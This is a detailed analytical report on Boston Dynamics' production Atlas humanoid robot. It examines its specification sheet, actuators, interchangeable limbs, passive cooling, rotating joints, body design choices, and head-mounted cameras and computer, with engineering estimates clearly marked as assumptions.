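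A pilot controlled the Atlas prototype, so its walk gave no evidence that it could decide what to do. The walk is still fair evidence of the prototype's balance. The pilot could choose where the robot went and when it waved, but nobody can correct a humanoid's lean by hand many times a second, so the robot's own control system had to do that. The demonstration appeared flawless. As the Associated Press pointed out, robot makers rarely risk a live show, and a Russian humanoid had fallen on its face in public two months earlier.

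At the exhibition that opened the next day, The Investor (2026) reported, the prototype carried out a production task at Hyundai's booth without a pilot, the first time it had done so live in public. According to Hyundai Motor Group (2026), the demonstrations included the part sequencing from the Metaplant trial, in which the robot took components from one shelf and sorted them onto another.

Boston Dynamics' engineers had trained the robot for the booth task over several days, using newly collected data. But in its strategy announcement, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) promised that most tasks would take less than a day to teach. The booth robot was a research machine being prepared for a trade show, so its training time does not disprove the claim. Still, a customer should ask whether "less than a day" includes collecting the data.

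The production Atlas was also on display at the booth, along with a hydraulic Atlas from 2016. Hyundai (2026) called the two electric robots the "Atlas prototype" and the "Atlas product" in its exhibition guide, which is clearer than "new Atlas". In photographs, they are easiest to tell apart by their knees and elbows. On the production robot, the lower part of each limb sits beside the upper part instead of in line with it. Cooling fins run along the outside of its arms and legs, and its batteries are visible.

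The static model showed what the production robot would look like, but not how well it worked. The design was also still changing. In the Boston Dynamics webinar in March, James Kuzio, who leads the team responsible for the robot's computer and sensors, said the company was on its fifth version of a humanoid head and would certainly make a sixth and seventh before shipping.

### The specification sheet

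The table gives all the technical entries in Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), the sales sheet of 23 December 2025.

| Entry | Published value |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.9 m (6.2 ft) |
| Weight | 90 kg (198 lb) |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Reach | 2.3 m (7.5 ft) |
| Weight capacity, instant | 50 kg (110 lb) |
| Weight capacity, sustained | 30 kg (66 lb) |
| Weight capacity, one-handed | 20 kg (44 lb) |
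| Sensing | Touch sensors in fingers and palm; 360° camera view |
| Battery life | 4 hours; 2 hours with heavy lifting |
| Battery swap | 3 minutes, done by the robot itself |
| Charging | 1.5 hours; 110 V, with 220 V optional |
| Protection rating | IP67 (keeps out dust and survives brief immersion) |
| Operating temperature | −20 to 40 °C (−4 to 104 °F) |
| Safety system | Human detection; fenceless guarding |
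| Workflow integrations | Barcode scanner; RFID (radio tags) |
| Operating modes | Autonomous; teleoperated with a virtual-reality headset; tablet control |
| Serviceability | Modular parts, replaceable on site; repair certification for customers |

The 50 kg capacity is the most widely quoted figure, usually without the word "instant". Boston Dynamics itself left the word out of its press release, writing that Atlas has "the strength to lift up to 50 kg". Hyundai called 50 kg the maximum payload. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* reported that Atlas can lift 110 pounds and referred readers to the *60 Minutes* segment, which shows a different robot. The 30 kg figure is the relevant one for planning a shift's work.

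In the English version of its strategy announcement, Hyundai also wrongly converted the temperature range of −4 to 104 °F to "20°C to 40° Celsius". The lower limit should be −20 °C, as in the sheet. The missing minus sign could mislead a buyer with a cold warehouse.

Hyundai also says Atlas keeps its full lifting strength throughout that temperature range. This matters most at the hot end, where a motor has more trouble shedding heat. The claim does not cover running time, and Briefly's *Hyundai's Atlas Robot From Boston Dynamics* warns that extreme temperatures will shorten the battery life considerably, which is likely for any battery in severe cold. Boston Dynamics does not say at what temperature Atlas gets its four-hour battery life.

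### Terms without definitions

Boston Dynamics explains few of the sheet's terms, and the missing definitions could change what a customer expects the robot to do.

The specified reach of 2.3 m is probably the height to which Atlas can raise its hands, but it could also be the span between them. A span of 2.3 m would exceed the robot's height by 40 cm, whereas a person's arm span is roughly equal to their height.

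The difference affects how far Atlas can reach into a container. If its shoulders are 1.55 m above the floor and half a metre apart (both guesses based on human proportions), a raised-hand height of 2.3 m would make each arm about 0.75 m long, while an arm span of 2.3 m would make each arm 0.9 m long. With the extra 15 cm, the robot might be able to get a part from the back of a deep bin without leaning in.

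Boston Dynamics doesn't define "instant", which could mean half a second or ten seconds. If Atlas can support 50 kg only while it straightens its legs, it can't carry that load to a shelf across the aisle. The company also doesn't state how long the motors can handle loads above 30 kg or how long they then need to cool.

Boston Dynamics writes in its launch post that Atlas can handle "repeated 30 kg (66 lbs) lifts with ease", which suggests that "sustained" means a series of lifts rather than one load held for hours. The company does not give the rate. At one lift a minute, the robot would move 1.8 tonnes an hour, but at one every five minutes it would move only 360 kg, and a person might be the better choice.

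The one-handed limit of 20 kg could be either brief or continuous. Doubling it gives 40 kg, which matches neither the brief two-handed limit of 50 kg nor the continuous one of 30 kg. Something besides the strength of each arm must therefore affect at least one of the limits. It could be the grip, heat in the legs and back, or the way a load on one side twists the trunk and upsets the robot's balance.

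Boston Dynamics gives a battery life of four hours for "typical use" in the launch post but doesn't describe that use. The company says "heavy lifting" halves the battery life, but doesn't give a weight or a lifting rate. It is unclear from the sheet whether the robot's 90 kg weight includes its batteries.

The sheet doesn't list how far the joints turn. Boston Dynamics' product page, *Atlas*, gives the range of motion as "Continuous", which suggests that every joint can rotate without a stop. Hyundai says more carefully that *most* of the degrees of freedom have fully rotational joints. That must be right, because the designers described the neck's nod as a movement of about 10 degrees, and fingers with fully rotating joints would have difficulty gripping objects.

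The lack of detail limits comparisons with other humanoids, whose makers may define the same terms differently. This is not unusual for a sales sheet, and a serious buyer would presumably get the details from Boston Dynamics.

### Why CBS reported a shorter robot

The electric prototype that CBS filmed in October 2025 was about 15 cm shorter than the production Atlas, based on the height CBS reported, 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 m). The weights are nearly the same. CBS reported 200 pounds (90.7 kg) for the prototype, and the specification sheet lists 90 kg (198 pounds) for the production robot.

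Boston Dynamics blurred the distinction between the prototype and the production robot in its launch post, which called Hyundai a customer "with a completed deployment last year". That deployment must have used the prototype, since the company had not yet started making the production version.

Rounding cannot account for the height difference. If Boston Dynamics rounded to the nearest tenth of a metre, the production robot could be from 1.85 to 1.95 m tall, still at least 10 cm taller than the robot CBS described. Posture might explain a few centimetres, because humanoids often stand with their knees slightly bent and neither source describes how the robot was standing.

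The height of "6.2 ft" in the sheet is a decimal figure, equal to 6 feet 2.4 inches, not 6 feet 2 inches. Converting 1.9 m directly gives 6 feet 2.8 inches, which is why many reports call the robot 6 feet 3 inches tall. The reach of "7.5 ft" likewise means 7 feet 6 inches.

The prototype's height is less certain than the production robot's because CBS seems to be the only source for it. The American Bazaar and eWeek give the same height and weight, but both were retelling the broadcast. CBS could have taken the height from Ackerman's 2016 report on the smaller hydraulic Atlas. But that report gives a weight of 180 pounds and CBS gives 200, so CBS more likely had current numbers for the robot it was filming.

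The safety gaps between its parts account for some of the production robot's extra height. The designers also said in the webinar that the robot uses the same actuators in many places, so making an actuator larger adds about four times as much to the robot's height. An extra 5 mm per actuator would make Atlas 2 cm taller. Each actuator would have to be almost 4 cm larger for this effect alone to explain 15 cm, so the gaps and other changes probably account for much of the difference.

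The production Atlas is 1.9 m tall, taller than roughly 19 out of 20 American men. The prototype was 1.75 m, about the average. Boston Dynamics promises that the production robot can use the same workstations as a customer's staff, and it may well be able to, since its joints bend further than a person's. But the prototype's success in the October trial at the parts warehouse does not show that a robot 15 cm taller will fit as easily under the same shelves.

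### Three generations compared

The hydraulic robot in the table below is the one from the August 2021 parkour videos, chosen because it was the most developed hydraulic version. Futurism described it as five feet tall and 190 pounds.

| | Hydraulic Atlas, 2021 | Electric prototype | Production Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.5 m | 1.75 m (CBS) | 1.9 m |
| Weight | About 85 kg | 91 kg (CBS) | 90 kg |
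| Joint drive | Oil under pressure from a central pump | Electric motors | Electric motors of a few standard types |
| Degrees of freedom | 20 | 50, probably including 14 in the grippers | 56 |
| Continuous rotation | Impractical for piston-driven joints | Arms, head and torso | Most joints |
| Lifting capacity | No comparable figure | More than 32 kg | 50 kg instant, 30 kg sustained |
| Running time | 30 to 60 minutes (2018 figure) | No comparable figure | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |

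Many of the 56 degrees of freedom are in the hands, so the rise from 20 does not mean that Boston Dynamics added 36 joints to the body. The step from 50 to 56 is also hard to interpret. One of the six probably lets the head nod, because the article by Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute on training the prototype lists only a side-to-side movement for its neck.

The production Atlas may well be stronger than the prototype, but the published lifting figures are not enough to establish this. The prototype's 32 kg limit comes from Hyundai's description of the CES booth, which does not specify whether the limit is brief or continuous. If it is brief, the production robot can lift about 55 per cent more, but if it is continuous, the production robot's continuous limit of 30 kg is no improvement.

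The production Atlas is 27 per cent taller than the 2021 robot but only about 6 per cent heavier. Enlarging the 2021 robot by 27 per cent in every direction would double its volume (1.27³ is about 2.05) and raise its weight to roughly 170 kg. That figure is realistic, since the first hydraulic Atlas was almost exactly as tall as the production robot, at 1.88 m, and weighed 150 kg without a battery.

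The prototype and the production Atlas are both electric, so the prototype helps to separate the effects of electric drive from those of designing a product. Features that both have and the hydraulic robot lacked may come from the motors, but electric drive cannot explain the differences between the two.

The electric drive accounts for the lower noise, the end of oil leaks and the continuous rotation that CBS News described in the prototype's arms, head and torso. It also means that the motors must constantly make corrections to hold the body rigid. Electric drive probably accounts for part of the longer running time too, because it avoids the energy losses in hydraulic valves. It is hard to tell how much, since the sheet gives no battery capacity and a bigger battery would also extend the time.

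The production robot has so few kinds of parts because it was designed for manufacture. Hyundai writes that Boston Dynamics reduced "more than fifty motors to three core types". This reduced the number of motor designs, but a robot with 56 degrees of freedom still needs dozens of motors. The engineers in the webinar spoke of two types, but they were discussing spare parts for the limbs, so the third may be elsewhere in the robot. The left and right legs are the same part, and so are the two arms, so a factory can make one leg design instead of two that mirror each other.

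Jackowski said in the press release that every component was also "designed for compatibility with automotive supply chains". Presumably this means that car-parts makers can mass-produce the components with methods they already know. The hydraulic Atlas, by contrast, had custom valves and 3D-printed legs.

A few of the changes, such as the safety gaps and the external batteries that Atlas can grasp, have more to do with where the robot will work than with how it is made, and they probably did not make it easier to manufacture.

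The two main causes also overlap, because Boston Dynamics could not have standardized the parts to the same extent without the new electric actuator. According to the hardware team, the actuator is compact and powerful enough for both the hip and the ankle.

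## Actuators, joints and limbs of the production robot

Two types of actuator move the main joints of the production Atlas. Chris Thorne, who leads the Atlas hardware team, explained in the Boston Dynamics webinar that using the same types in joints as different as the hip and the ankle makes the rest of the robot much simpler.

### The two types

Thorne said each robot has 10 actuators of one type and 13 of the other, but he seemed to be speaking from memory, so the total of 23 may not be exact. That total would leave 33 of the 56 degrees of freedom for smaller joints, presumably most of them in the hands. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* also describes two types of actuator, but only "for the body", so the third type of motor that Hyundai mentions is probably in the hands or the neck.

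Thorne values the repetition mainly because it helps his team find faults. Suppose the company builds ten robots, and a fault affects one actuator in a hundred. If all 23 actuators were different designs, the engineers would have ten copies of each, and their chance of seeing the fault would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 13 identical actuators in every robot, they have 130 copies, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 per cent. But any flaw they miss in the shared design will be in more than half of the main joints of every Atlas.

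Having only two types of actuator also makes the robot easier to simulate. Atlas learns many of its movements in simulation, and these work on the real robot only if the simulated actuators have the right friction, delay and strength. Engineers have to measure and model these properties for just two types. Both are rotary, which also makes simulation easier because a rotary actuator turns the joint directly and has the same leverage at every angle. A piston pushing on a lever loses half its torque when the angle between them closes from 90 degrees to 30. Rodriguez and colleagues report that a movement that looks good in simulation now generally looks good on the robot, and that they can train a behaviour one day and test it the next.

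Because the joints share actuator designs, some probably get a bigger actuator than they need. The excess weight is most harmful near the end of a limb, where the robot has to swing it back and forth. Thorne acknowledged that the varied actuators on the older robots suited their positions better. His team evidently accepted slightly heavier limbs to get a much shorter parts list.

### How good the actuators are

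Thorne said in the webinar that the company's actuators offer "something like 2 to 5 times more performance" than any it could buy, depending on the metric. He did not name the metrics, which could include torque per kilogram, power per kilogram or efficiency.

The choice of measure matters because some are easy to improve at the expense of others. For example, an actuator that delivers 100 newton-metres at 10 radians a second (about 95 revolutions a minute) produces 1,000 watts. Doubling its gear ratio would give roughly 200 newton-metres at half the speed, which would almost double the torque per kilogram but leave the power unchanged. A walking robot needs both torque and speed, and a fivefold lead in one could come with a much smaller lead in the other. Thorne's claim is plausible, since the robot's unusual layout depends on compact actuators, but nobody outside the company can check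 it without knowing which metric and products he had in mind.

In a November 2026 experiment, Boston Dynamics replaced the robot's feet with wheels, partly to test whether the motors could keep delivering high torque and speed while holding the robot up as it accelerated, turned and braked. According to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026), Atlas jumped, spun through a full turn and landed on its wheels at the first attempt. This is good evidence that the actuators are powerful and that the software controls them well. It provides little evidence of how they would perform over a whole shift of lifting, because the video lasts less than three minutes and The Korea Times gives no torque or temperature readings.

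The reduction in parts goes beyond the actuators. Alberto Rodriguez told Koetsier that the new Atlas is "almost an order of magnitude" less complex than the previous generation, with far fewer parts and far fewer unique ones. He gave no parts count, so the figure is best read as an engineer's impression. The previous generation was presumably the electric prototype, in which case the improvement came from redesigning an electric robot, not from giving up hydraulics.

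### Limbs that fit either side

Atlas can use the same part on its left and right sides because its limbs have no front or back. A person's legs are mirror images, so turning a left leg round does not make it a right leg.

The robot's left leg can serve as a right leg if it is turned half a turn about a vertical axis, so that its original front faces backwards. It still works in this position because the knee bends equally well in both directions and the foot extends as far behind the ankle as in front. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the symmetrical feet to the robot's ability to walk equally well forwards and backwards, but feet with toes at one end would also have prevented the legs from being interchangeable.

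In the trunk, the structure that joins the two shoulders is also identical to the one that joins the two sides of the pelvis. Aaron Yabroff, the company's head of industrial design, said in the webinar that the shoulder therefore had to look exactly like the hip. The arms and legs are different parts, although the upper arm and upper leg look much alike.

In its launch post, Boston Dynamics promises that a customer can replace any limb on site in under five minutes. Once a technician has swapped a damaged arm for a spare, the robot can return to work. The damaged arm can then be repaired at a workbench, where one of the two standard motors can replace a failed motor in any joint. On the smaller hydraulic Atlas, a fault inside a leg took about four hours to repair, and the robot was out of use during that time.

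Interchangeable limbs also let the same number of spares cover more breakages. A factory with two spare arms that fit either side can repair any two robots that each break one arm before the next delivery. If the spares were one left arm and one right arm, both breakages would be on the same side about half the time, leaving one robot idle.

Quick replacement matters because a robot with many actuators will break down fairly often even if each one is reliable. If each of 23 actuators failed on average once in 50,000 hours (an assumed figure), the robot would lose one about every 2,170 hours, or every three months of round-the-clock operation. A five-minute repair would hardly affect output. But the five minutes probably doesn't include noticing the fault, fetching the spare or getting a disabled 90 kg robot into a position where someone can work on it, which could easily take longer than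 the swap.

James Kuzio pointed out that fast repairs could also change how tough the robot needs to be. Robots fall all the time in the lab, he said, and strengthening a part usually makes it heavier, more expensive or harder to assemble. A company that can get a robot working again within minutes may reasonably accept a few more breakages in return for a lighter design. Boston Dynamics has not yet decided how to make this trade-off.

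The same joints between modules make design mistakes easier to correct. The engineers are choosing hardware in 2026 for behaviours they expect the robot to have in 2028 and 2030, and they admitted that they would not guess everything correctly. If an arm turns out to be wrong for the work, they can redesign it without starting again on the rest of the robot. They can also improve several modules at once and fit each when it is ready, so a late part doesn't delay the software developers.

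### Getting rid of heat

The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of its torque, which can help explain why Atlas has two lifting limits, 50 kg and 30 kg. Holding 50 kg at the same distance from the body as 30 kg takes 50/30, or about 1.67, times the torque, so the windings produce 1.67², or about 2.8, times the heat. This calculation ignores the weight of the arms, which the motors have to hold up in both cases. If the arms are equivalent to another 10 kg at the hands, the heat ratio falls to (60/40)², or 2.25.

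Motors also take time to warm up. Suppose that continuous work with 30 kg would eventually bring the windings to their temperature limit, and that they approach a steady temperature exponentially with a time constant τ. Under 2.8 times the heat, windings that start at room temperature reach the limit after τ × ln(2.78/1.78), or 0.45τ. That is 27 seconds if τ is one minute and four and a half minutes if τ is ten. A robot that has been lifting 30 kg all morning is already at the limit, so the length of an "instant" lift may depend on what Atlas was doing beforehand. If the limit is only a second or two even for a cold robot, something other than heat must set it, such as the strength of the gears or the robot's balance.

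How Atlas holds a load can matter as much as the load's weight. Rodriguez and colleagues describe training the robot to pick up a small fridge and carry it across a room. They trained it with simulated loads of 50 to 70 pounds, but the real robot carried a fridge that weighed more than 100 pounds (45 kg) with its contents. This is well above the sustained limit of 30 kg, but Atlas hugged the fridge against its body. If the fridge's centre of mass was 25 cm in front of the shoulders, they had to supply about 110 newton-metres of torque, less than the 147 needed to hold a 30 kg part at half a metre. The lift shows impressive control, but it does not show that the specification sheet understates what the motors can do.

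In *Humanoid Robots Are Still a Body Problem with Jerry Pratt (Persona AI)*, Jerry Pratt of Persona AI, another humanoid company, says designers can cool a humanoid by blowing air with fans or exposing large fins to the surrounding air, or can consider water cooling. Boston Dynamics chose fins for Atlas. The robot's only fan is in its head, and there are none on the actuators.

Fins enlarge the surface through which heat escapes. Air next to the metal warms and rises, cooler air replaces it, and the movement of the limbs stirs the air further. On Atlas, air can also flow behind the padding. Fans would have moved more air, but each would have added noise and another part that could fail. They would probably also have made it harder to keep out dust and water.

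Yabroff recalled in the webinar that passive cooling became a goal only partway through the project. Thorne's team first made the actuators as efficient as it could, so that there was less heat to remove. It then had to show by analysis that every actuator would stay cool enough during all of the robot's behaviours and at all the temperatures it would meet in industry. Thorne counts the result among the things he is proudest of.

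Fins become less effective as the room warms, because the heat they shed is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the metal and the air. If the metal's limit is 80°C (a guess), the difference is 60 degrees in a 20°C room but only 40 degrees in a 40°C room, the top of the specified range, so the robot can shed only two-thirds as much heat. Since the motors' heat rises with the square of torque, they can sustain √(2/3), or 82 per cent, of the torque they could in the cooler room.

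Hyundai claims that the robot keeps its full lifting strength at every permitted temperature. If heat limits continuous lifting, this implies that Boston Dynamics set the 30 kg figure for the hottest conditions. On the same assumptions, the robot could sustain about 37 kg at 20°C. Thorne's account of the analysis is consistent with this reading, but the company doesn't publish the curve of load against temperature needed to test it.

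Atlas's upper temperature limit of 104°F could still restrict its use in some jobs. A closed trailer can exceed that on a summer afternoon, and Rodriguez and colleagues mention that Stretch unloads trucks in "triple-digit temperatures", meaning above 100°F.

They also argue that Atlas can do handstands and backflips because of its excellent thermal management, and that it will therefore be able to work in hot places. The backflip is weak evidence for this, because it lasts only about a second and the metal of the motors can absorb such a short burst of heat without the fins. Hours of lifting in a hot building would be a much better test.

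### Joints that keep turning

Cables normally limit how far a robot's joint can turn. The cables that carry power and data to motors further along the limb twist as the joint rotates, so designers add a stop before they twist too far. Even within that range, the cables bend with every movement. A joint that moves back and forth once every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day, or more than three million times a year.

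Scott Kuindersma told CBS News that robots often become unreliable because their wires break. The production robot, like the electric prototype, has no wires across its rotating joints. Rodriguez and colleagues call cables across joints the main cause of hardware failures in actuators, and say that removing them also allows continuous rotation. For a factory, fewer broken wires may matter more than the extra movement.

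They do not explain how electricity crosses the joint instead. The usual device is a slip ring, in which springy contacts slide on metal rings as the joint turns. Slip rings wear too, and dirt or vibration can interrupt the connection. If Atlas uses them, Boston Dynamics has replaced one source of wear with another that it presumably considers easier to manage.

Continuous rotation saves time when a joint would otherwise have to unwind. Suppose a wrist is at 170 degrees and needs to get to 190. Without a stop, it turns 20 degrees. With a stop at 180 degrees, it has to turn 340 degrees the other way. At half a turn per second, the longer route takes almost two seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for the shorter one.

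Atlas used the same freedom in its waist during the fridge demonstration, turning its torso 180 degrees before squatting to lift. This is useful in a narrow aisle, because a person carrying a fridge would need room to turn with it.

The wheel experiment showed directly that Atlas's ankle joint has no stops. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) quotes The Robot Report on how Andy Wu, a controls engineer, added the wheels. He attached a scooter rim to the existing ankle actuator with a single custom adapter, and in the simulation he treated each wheel as an ankle that could spin continuously. An ordinary ankle would have stopped the wheel before it completed a turn. Boston Dynamics has no plans to sell a wheeled Atlas.

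Even with joints that rotate continuously, an arm can't reach every position because it would hit the head or the hips. The designers dealt with this partly through the shape of the body and partly through the robot's behaviour, such as moving its head or hips out of the way.

### Gaps, offsets and height

A robot's parts can crush a finger where they close on each other. They can do so even with the power off, when people move the robot by hand and its limbs swing under their own weight. The one-inch (2.5 cm) gaps on Atlas leave room for a finger, but not for a fist or forearm.

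The gaps between the head and the shoulders, and between the pelvis and the middle of the back, make Atlas taller. At the knees and elbows, the designers used what Yabroff calls offset links, which make the robot wider. The lower leg sits beside the upper leg and swings past it, so the space between them stays open, whereas a human calf folds against the back of the thigh and closes that space. This also lets the knee bend much further, which is necessary for the legs to be interchangeable.

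Offset joints put more stress on the structure because the load no longer runs in a straight line through the limb. If a 90 kg robot rested its whole weight on one leg, and the two halves of that leg were offset by an assumed 10 cm, the knee would have to resist a sideways bending load of about 88 newton-metres. The bearings and frame carry this load without using motor power, but they have to be stiff enough to do so.

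The cooling fins take up space that is also needed for the gaps. The fins get hot, so the designers wanted even more clearance around them, while Thorne's team wanted larger fins. Yabroff remembered late-night discussions in which the engineers asked for a couple more millimetres and he wondered how much taller that would make the robot.

His worry makes sense because the same actuator sits at several levels between the floor and the top of the robot, so any increase in its size adds about four times as much to the robot's height. Longer limbs also need more torque to hold the same load, which pushes the designer towards an even larger actuator. If each joint had a different actuator, the engineers could have enlarged only the one in the knee.

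Aya Durbin, the director of product for Atlas, described the robot's height as a deliberate choice in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026). She wanted it to reach the top shelf without a stepladder and to have arms long enough for the back of a pallet, so that a customer who moved it to another job would not find that it couldn't reach. She conceded that many tasks don't require the height.

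Durbin gave a similar reason for the robot's strength. The company is aiming at containers of 50 to 60 pounds (23 to 27 kg), just under the 30 kg sustained limit, which workers are supposed to move with a lifting aid but often carry by hand. The designers' account is compatible with Durbin's, because she wanted a tall robot and the gaps and actuators probably added some height.

### How human the body should be

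Boston Dynamics has argued since 2024 that a humanoid need not move like a human. *Electric New Era for Atlas* called the human form useful in a world that people had designed for themselves, but did not accept the human range of motion as a limit. Playter told CBS News, "Don't limit yourself to what people can do". Yabroff wanted Atlas to look like a piece of equipment. He objected that with closer imitation, the robot starts to become a mannequin and its designers end up with the same problem as everyone else.

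Other American companies, including Figure, 1X and Tesla, keep their robots much closer to the human body. The essay *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* sets out the case for this approach but finds "a lot of holes" in it.

One argument for a humanlike body is that a person wearing a headset can control it more easily, and teleoperated demonstrations are a major source of training data. The shape of the elbow may matter little, because the operator of the electric prototype guided its hands and software positioned the rest of the arm. The greater difficulty is that people won't demonstrate movements they wouldn't think of or can't make, such as turning the waist through 180 degrees.

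Boston Dynamics uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error in simulation. For the fridge task, Rodriguez and colleagues started with a simple animation instead of a human demonstration so that they could use the robot's full range of motion. Atlas then practised for millions of simulated hours. In the wheel experiment, the robot learned to roll on its wheels during a sideways dash without being shown how, which surprised Wu. These examples support the company's case for using reinforcement learning for movements that depend on strength and balance. They are less convincing for fiddly work with the hands, which is harder to simulate and for which the company still uses demonstrations.

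The internet has an enormous amount of video of people doing things, and a human-shaped robot might learn from it more directly than other robots could. 1X has used such video to train its robots. The essayist responds with research from Physical Intelligence, whose robots are plain arms with two-fingered grippers. When its researchers trained a model on human and robot data together, the model learned to represent the same task similarly for both bodies. This suggests that a robot doesn't need to closely resemble a human to learn from human data, at least for simple tasks. The essayist acknowledges that the tasks didn't require much dexterity and that the result might not hold for harder ones.

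Tools that people already own should also be easier for human-like robots to use. *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* says that Elon Musk often makes this argument, but that the advantage will probably last only a couple of years, because companies will redesign their tools for robots just as cities rebuilt their streets for cars. For example, it says warehouses probably won't still be buying forklifts without built-in automation in ten years.

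That may be right in the long run, but a factory buying Atlas now will judge it on the next few years. Boston Dynamics tells customers that most of them will see a return within two years. The company also makes the same argument as its competitors. Nik Noel, its vice-president of marketing and communications, says in Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future* that "the world is built around humans". In October 2026, the company showed a new hand for Atlas that can use drills and grinders, as Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) reported. So Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to use human tools and disputes only that this requires a human body. The offset elbow doesn't stop Atlas from using a drill as long as its hand can hold it.

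The hand need not closely copy human anatomy, for the same reason the legs need not. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes Rodriguez telling IEEE Spectrum that many current robot hands give up "reliability and manufacturability". Fitting all the machinery into the size and shape of a human hand tends to make the hand fragile or expensive.

The remaining argument is that workers can more easily judge what a human-shaped machine can do if its abilities are also roughly human, and they may find it more pleasant to have around. Atlas, however, can reverse its torso and walk off in what looked like the wrong direction. The essayist thinks people will learn what Atlas can do, as they would with any distinctive product. Factory workers do learn to predict how forklifts move, even though forklifts steer from the back and swing out in ways a car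 doesn't, but a forklift has far fewer ways to move than a robot with 56 degrees of freedom. Evidence from workers who had spent some weeks beside the robot would support Boston Dynamics' case better than the favourable reactions to its appearance that Thorne's team described.

If Boston Dynamics is willing to depart from the human body, it could also have used wheels instead of legs. The essay compares Atlas with the Mech, a large wheeled robot from the company Dexterity that can lift 60 kg. Rodriguez told Koetsier that legs are no longer much more complicated than wheels. A base that can roll in any direction usually has four wheels with two actuators each, and he considers that total of eight almost equal to the number in two legs. This understates the complexity of legs a little, since each leg needs six joints to put its foot at any position and angle, for a total of twelve.

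His point about space is stronger. A wheeled base has to be wide in every direction the arm might reach, or the robot will tip over. A robot with legs can place its feet to suit the load and stay narrow in the other direction, which helps in crowded warehouses. Legs can also climb stairs and cross the gap between a loading dock and a trailer. The essayist considers rough ground a minor reason for legs, because companies can change their floors. Amazon developed ways to make flatter floors for its warehouse robots.

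Durbin's defence of legs applies mainly to her own company. When her interviewer suggested that wheels would bring a robot to market sooner, she replied that Boston Dynamics had worked on mobility for 30 years, so its engineers could spend less time on walking and more on handling objects, which she regards as the harder problem.

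## Head, cameras, computer and hands

The hydraulic Atlas had no neck, and Boston Dynamics debated whether its electric successor needed a head that could turn. In a second Boston Dynamics webinar, on how people and robots work together, the company's director of human-robot interaction, Mario Bollini, said a head is one more thing that can break. Designers who cared only about cost and reliability would probably have left it out, he said. The company wanted one because people learn a lot from where somebody is looking. If Atlas turns its head towards a part, a worker nearby can guess that it is about to pick the part up.

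### Cameras and the view around them

In the Boston Dynamics hardware webinar, the engineers said that putting the cameras in the head gives Atlas "a fighting chance" of seeing past its own body. A camera on the chest would lose much of its view whenever the arms lifted a box.

Each camera's field of view is a pyramid that widens away from the lens. The designers tried to keep the rest of the robot out of these pyramids, just as they kept the paths of the arms clear. The hands are an exception, because Atlas has to see them to judge where they are relative to an object.

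Atlas has cameras all round its head, which give it a 360-degree view. One of the engineers explained this choice by saying that everyone accepts it when a worker steps backwards and bumps into something, but that the same mistake by a robot is "almost unacceptable" because the technology to avoid it exists. Bollini said Atlas would probably still turn to face someone who came up from behind, so that the person would know it could see them.

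The carrying handles on the robot's back block part of this view. If a handle is 3 cm wide and 20 cm from the camera (both guesses), it hides a strip 45 cm wide at a distance of 3 m, about the width of a person's shoulders. A second camera might cover the gap. Otherwise the robot has to move to see the hidden area, which the engineers accepted because they considered the handles too important for safety to leave out.

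The company does not list the number, type or resolution of the cameras in its specification sheet. It also does not explain whether "360°" applies only at head height or down to the floor. The shoulders must hide some of the floor on either side of the robot, at least until it leans or turns.

### The neck and the light ring

The neck has two joints. One turns the head from side to side, and the other tilts it up and down. The tilting joint was originally meant to let the robot nod to acknowledge a person who walked in or gave a command. The team nearly dropped it because the designers came to doubt that nodding was worth a motor.

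The engineers kept the tilt because the robot needed it to see. Looking down a few degrees further brings the feet into view. For example, if a camera is 1.8 m above the floor and can see down to 75 degrees below the horizontal, the nearest floor it can see is 48 cm in front of it. Tilting the camera down another 10 degrees reduces that to 16 cm, roughly where the toes would be. The engineers said they use the upward tilt even more, when the robot is reaching for something on a high shelf.

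The front of the head has a thick silicone ring that lights up. Yabroff wanted the ring to act as padding as well as a signal. It also spared him from designing a face with a pair of eyes, and he called it "a face without becoming too literal". A second ring at the back and a light on a short mast make the signals visible from other directions.

The company is still working out what the lights should mean. Leland Hepler, a product designer and former Disney animator, suggested that an occasional blink could show that the robot is still running, and that a dot moving round the ring could show that it is thinking. The moving dot would help a factory worker decide whether to wait for a motionless robot or call a technician. Bollini said a light on the head also comes on when Atlas is recording training data, and that the robot will not use its cameras to monitor staff.

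### A computer on a neck

James Kuzio, who worked on more than 30 personal computers at Apple, called the computer in Atlas's head the most challenging of his career. It has to perform like a powerful desktop, be as robust as a mobile device, and be waterproof to meet the robot's IP67 rating.

The engineers did not explain in the webinar why they put the computer in the head, but a likely advantage is that it sits close to the cameras. A single two-megapixel camera recording 30 full-colour frames a second produces about 1.4 gigabits of raw data a second. With the computer beside the cameras, none of that data has to cross the neck joint, which can rotate continuously and has no wires running through it.

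The disadvantage is that the head has the furthest to fall. Kuzio described a robot tripping and its head dropping from a height of 2 m onto the edge of a table. After a free fall of 2 m, the head would be moving at 6.3 metres per second, or about 23 km/h. If padding brought it to rest over 2 cm, the average deceleration would be 100 times the acceleration of gravity. If it stopped over 2 mm, the average would be 1,000 times. A table edge makes the impact worse by concentrating the force on a small area.

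The team is designing for a 2 m fall, but the specification sheet lists no drop rating. The company has not yet decided how tough the head must be.

Waterproofing makes cooling harder. A sealed computer can't blow room air across its chips, as a desktop computer does, without letting in water and dust, so the heat has to pass through the wall of the housing. This is very probably why the head contains the robot's only fan, though the engineers did not say whether it sits inside or outside the seal. A fan inside could carry heat from the chips to the wall, while one outside could cool the wall faster but would have to withstand water and dust.

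The computer also runs on the battery. If it drew 300 watts, which is plausible for a powerful desktop, it would use 1.2 kilowatt-hours over the robot's four-hour battery life, about a third of the 2015 hydraulic Atlas's battery capacity.

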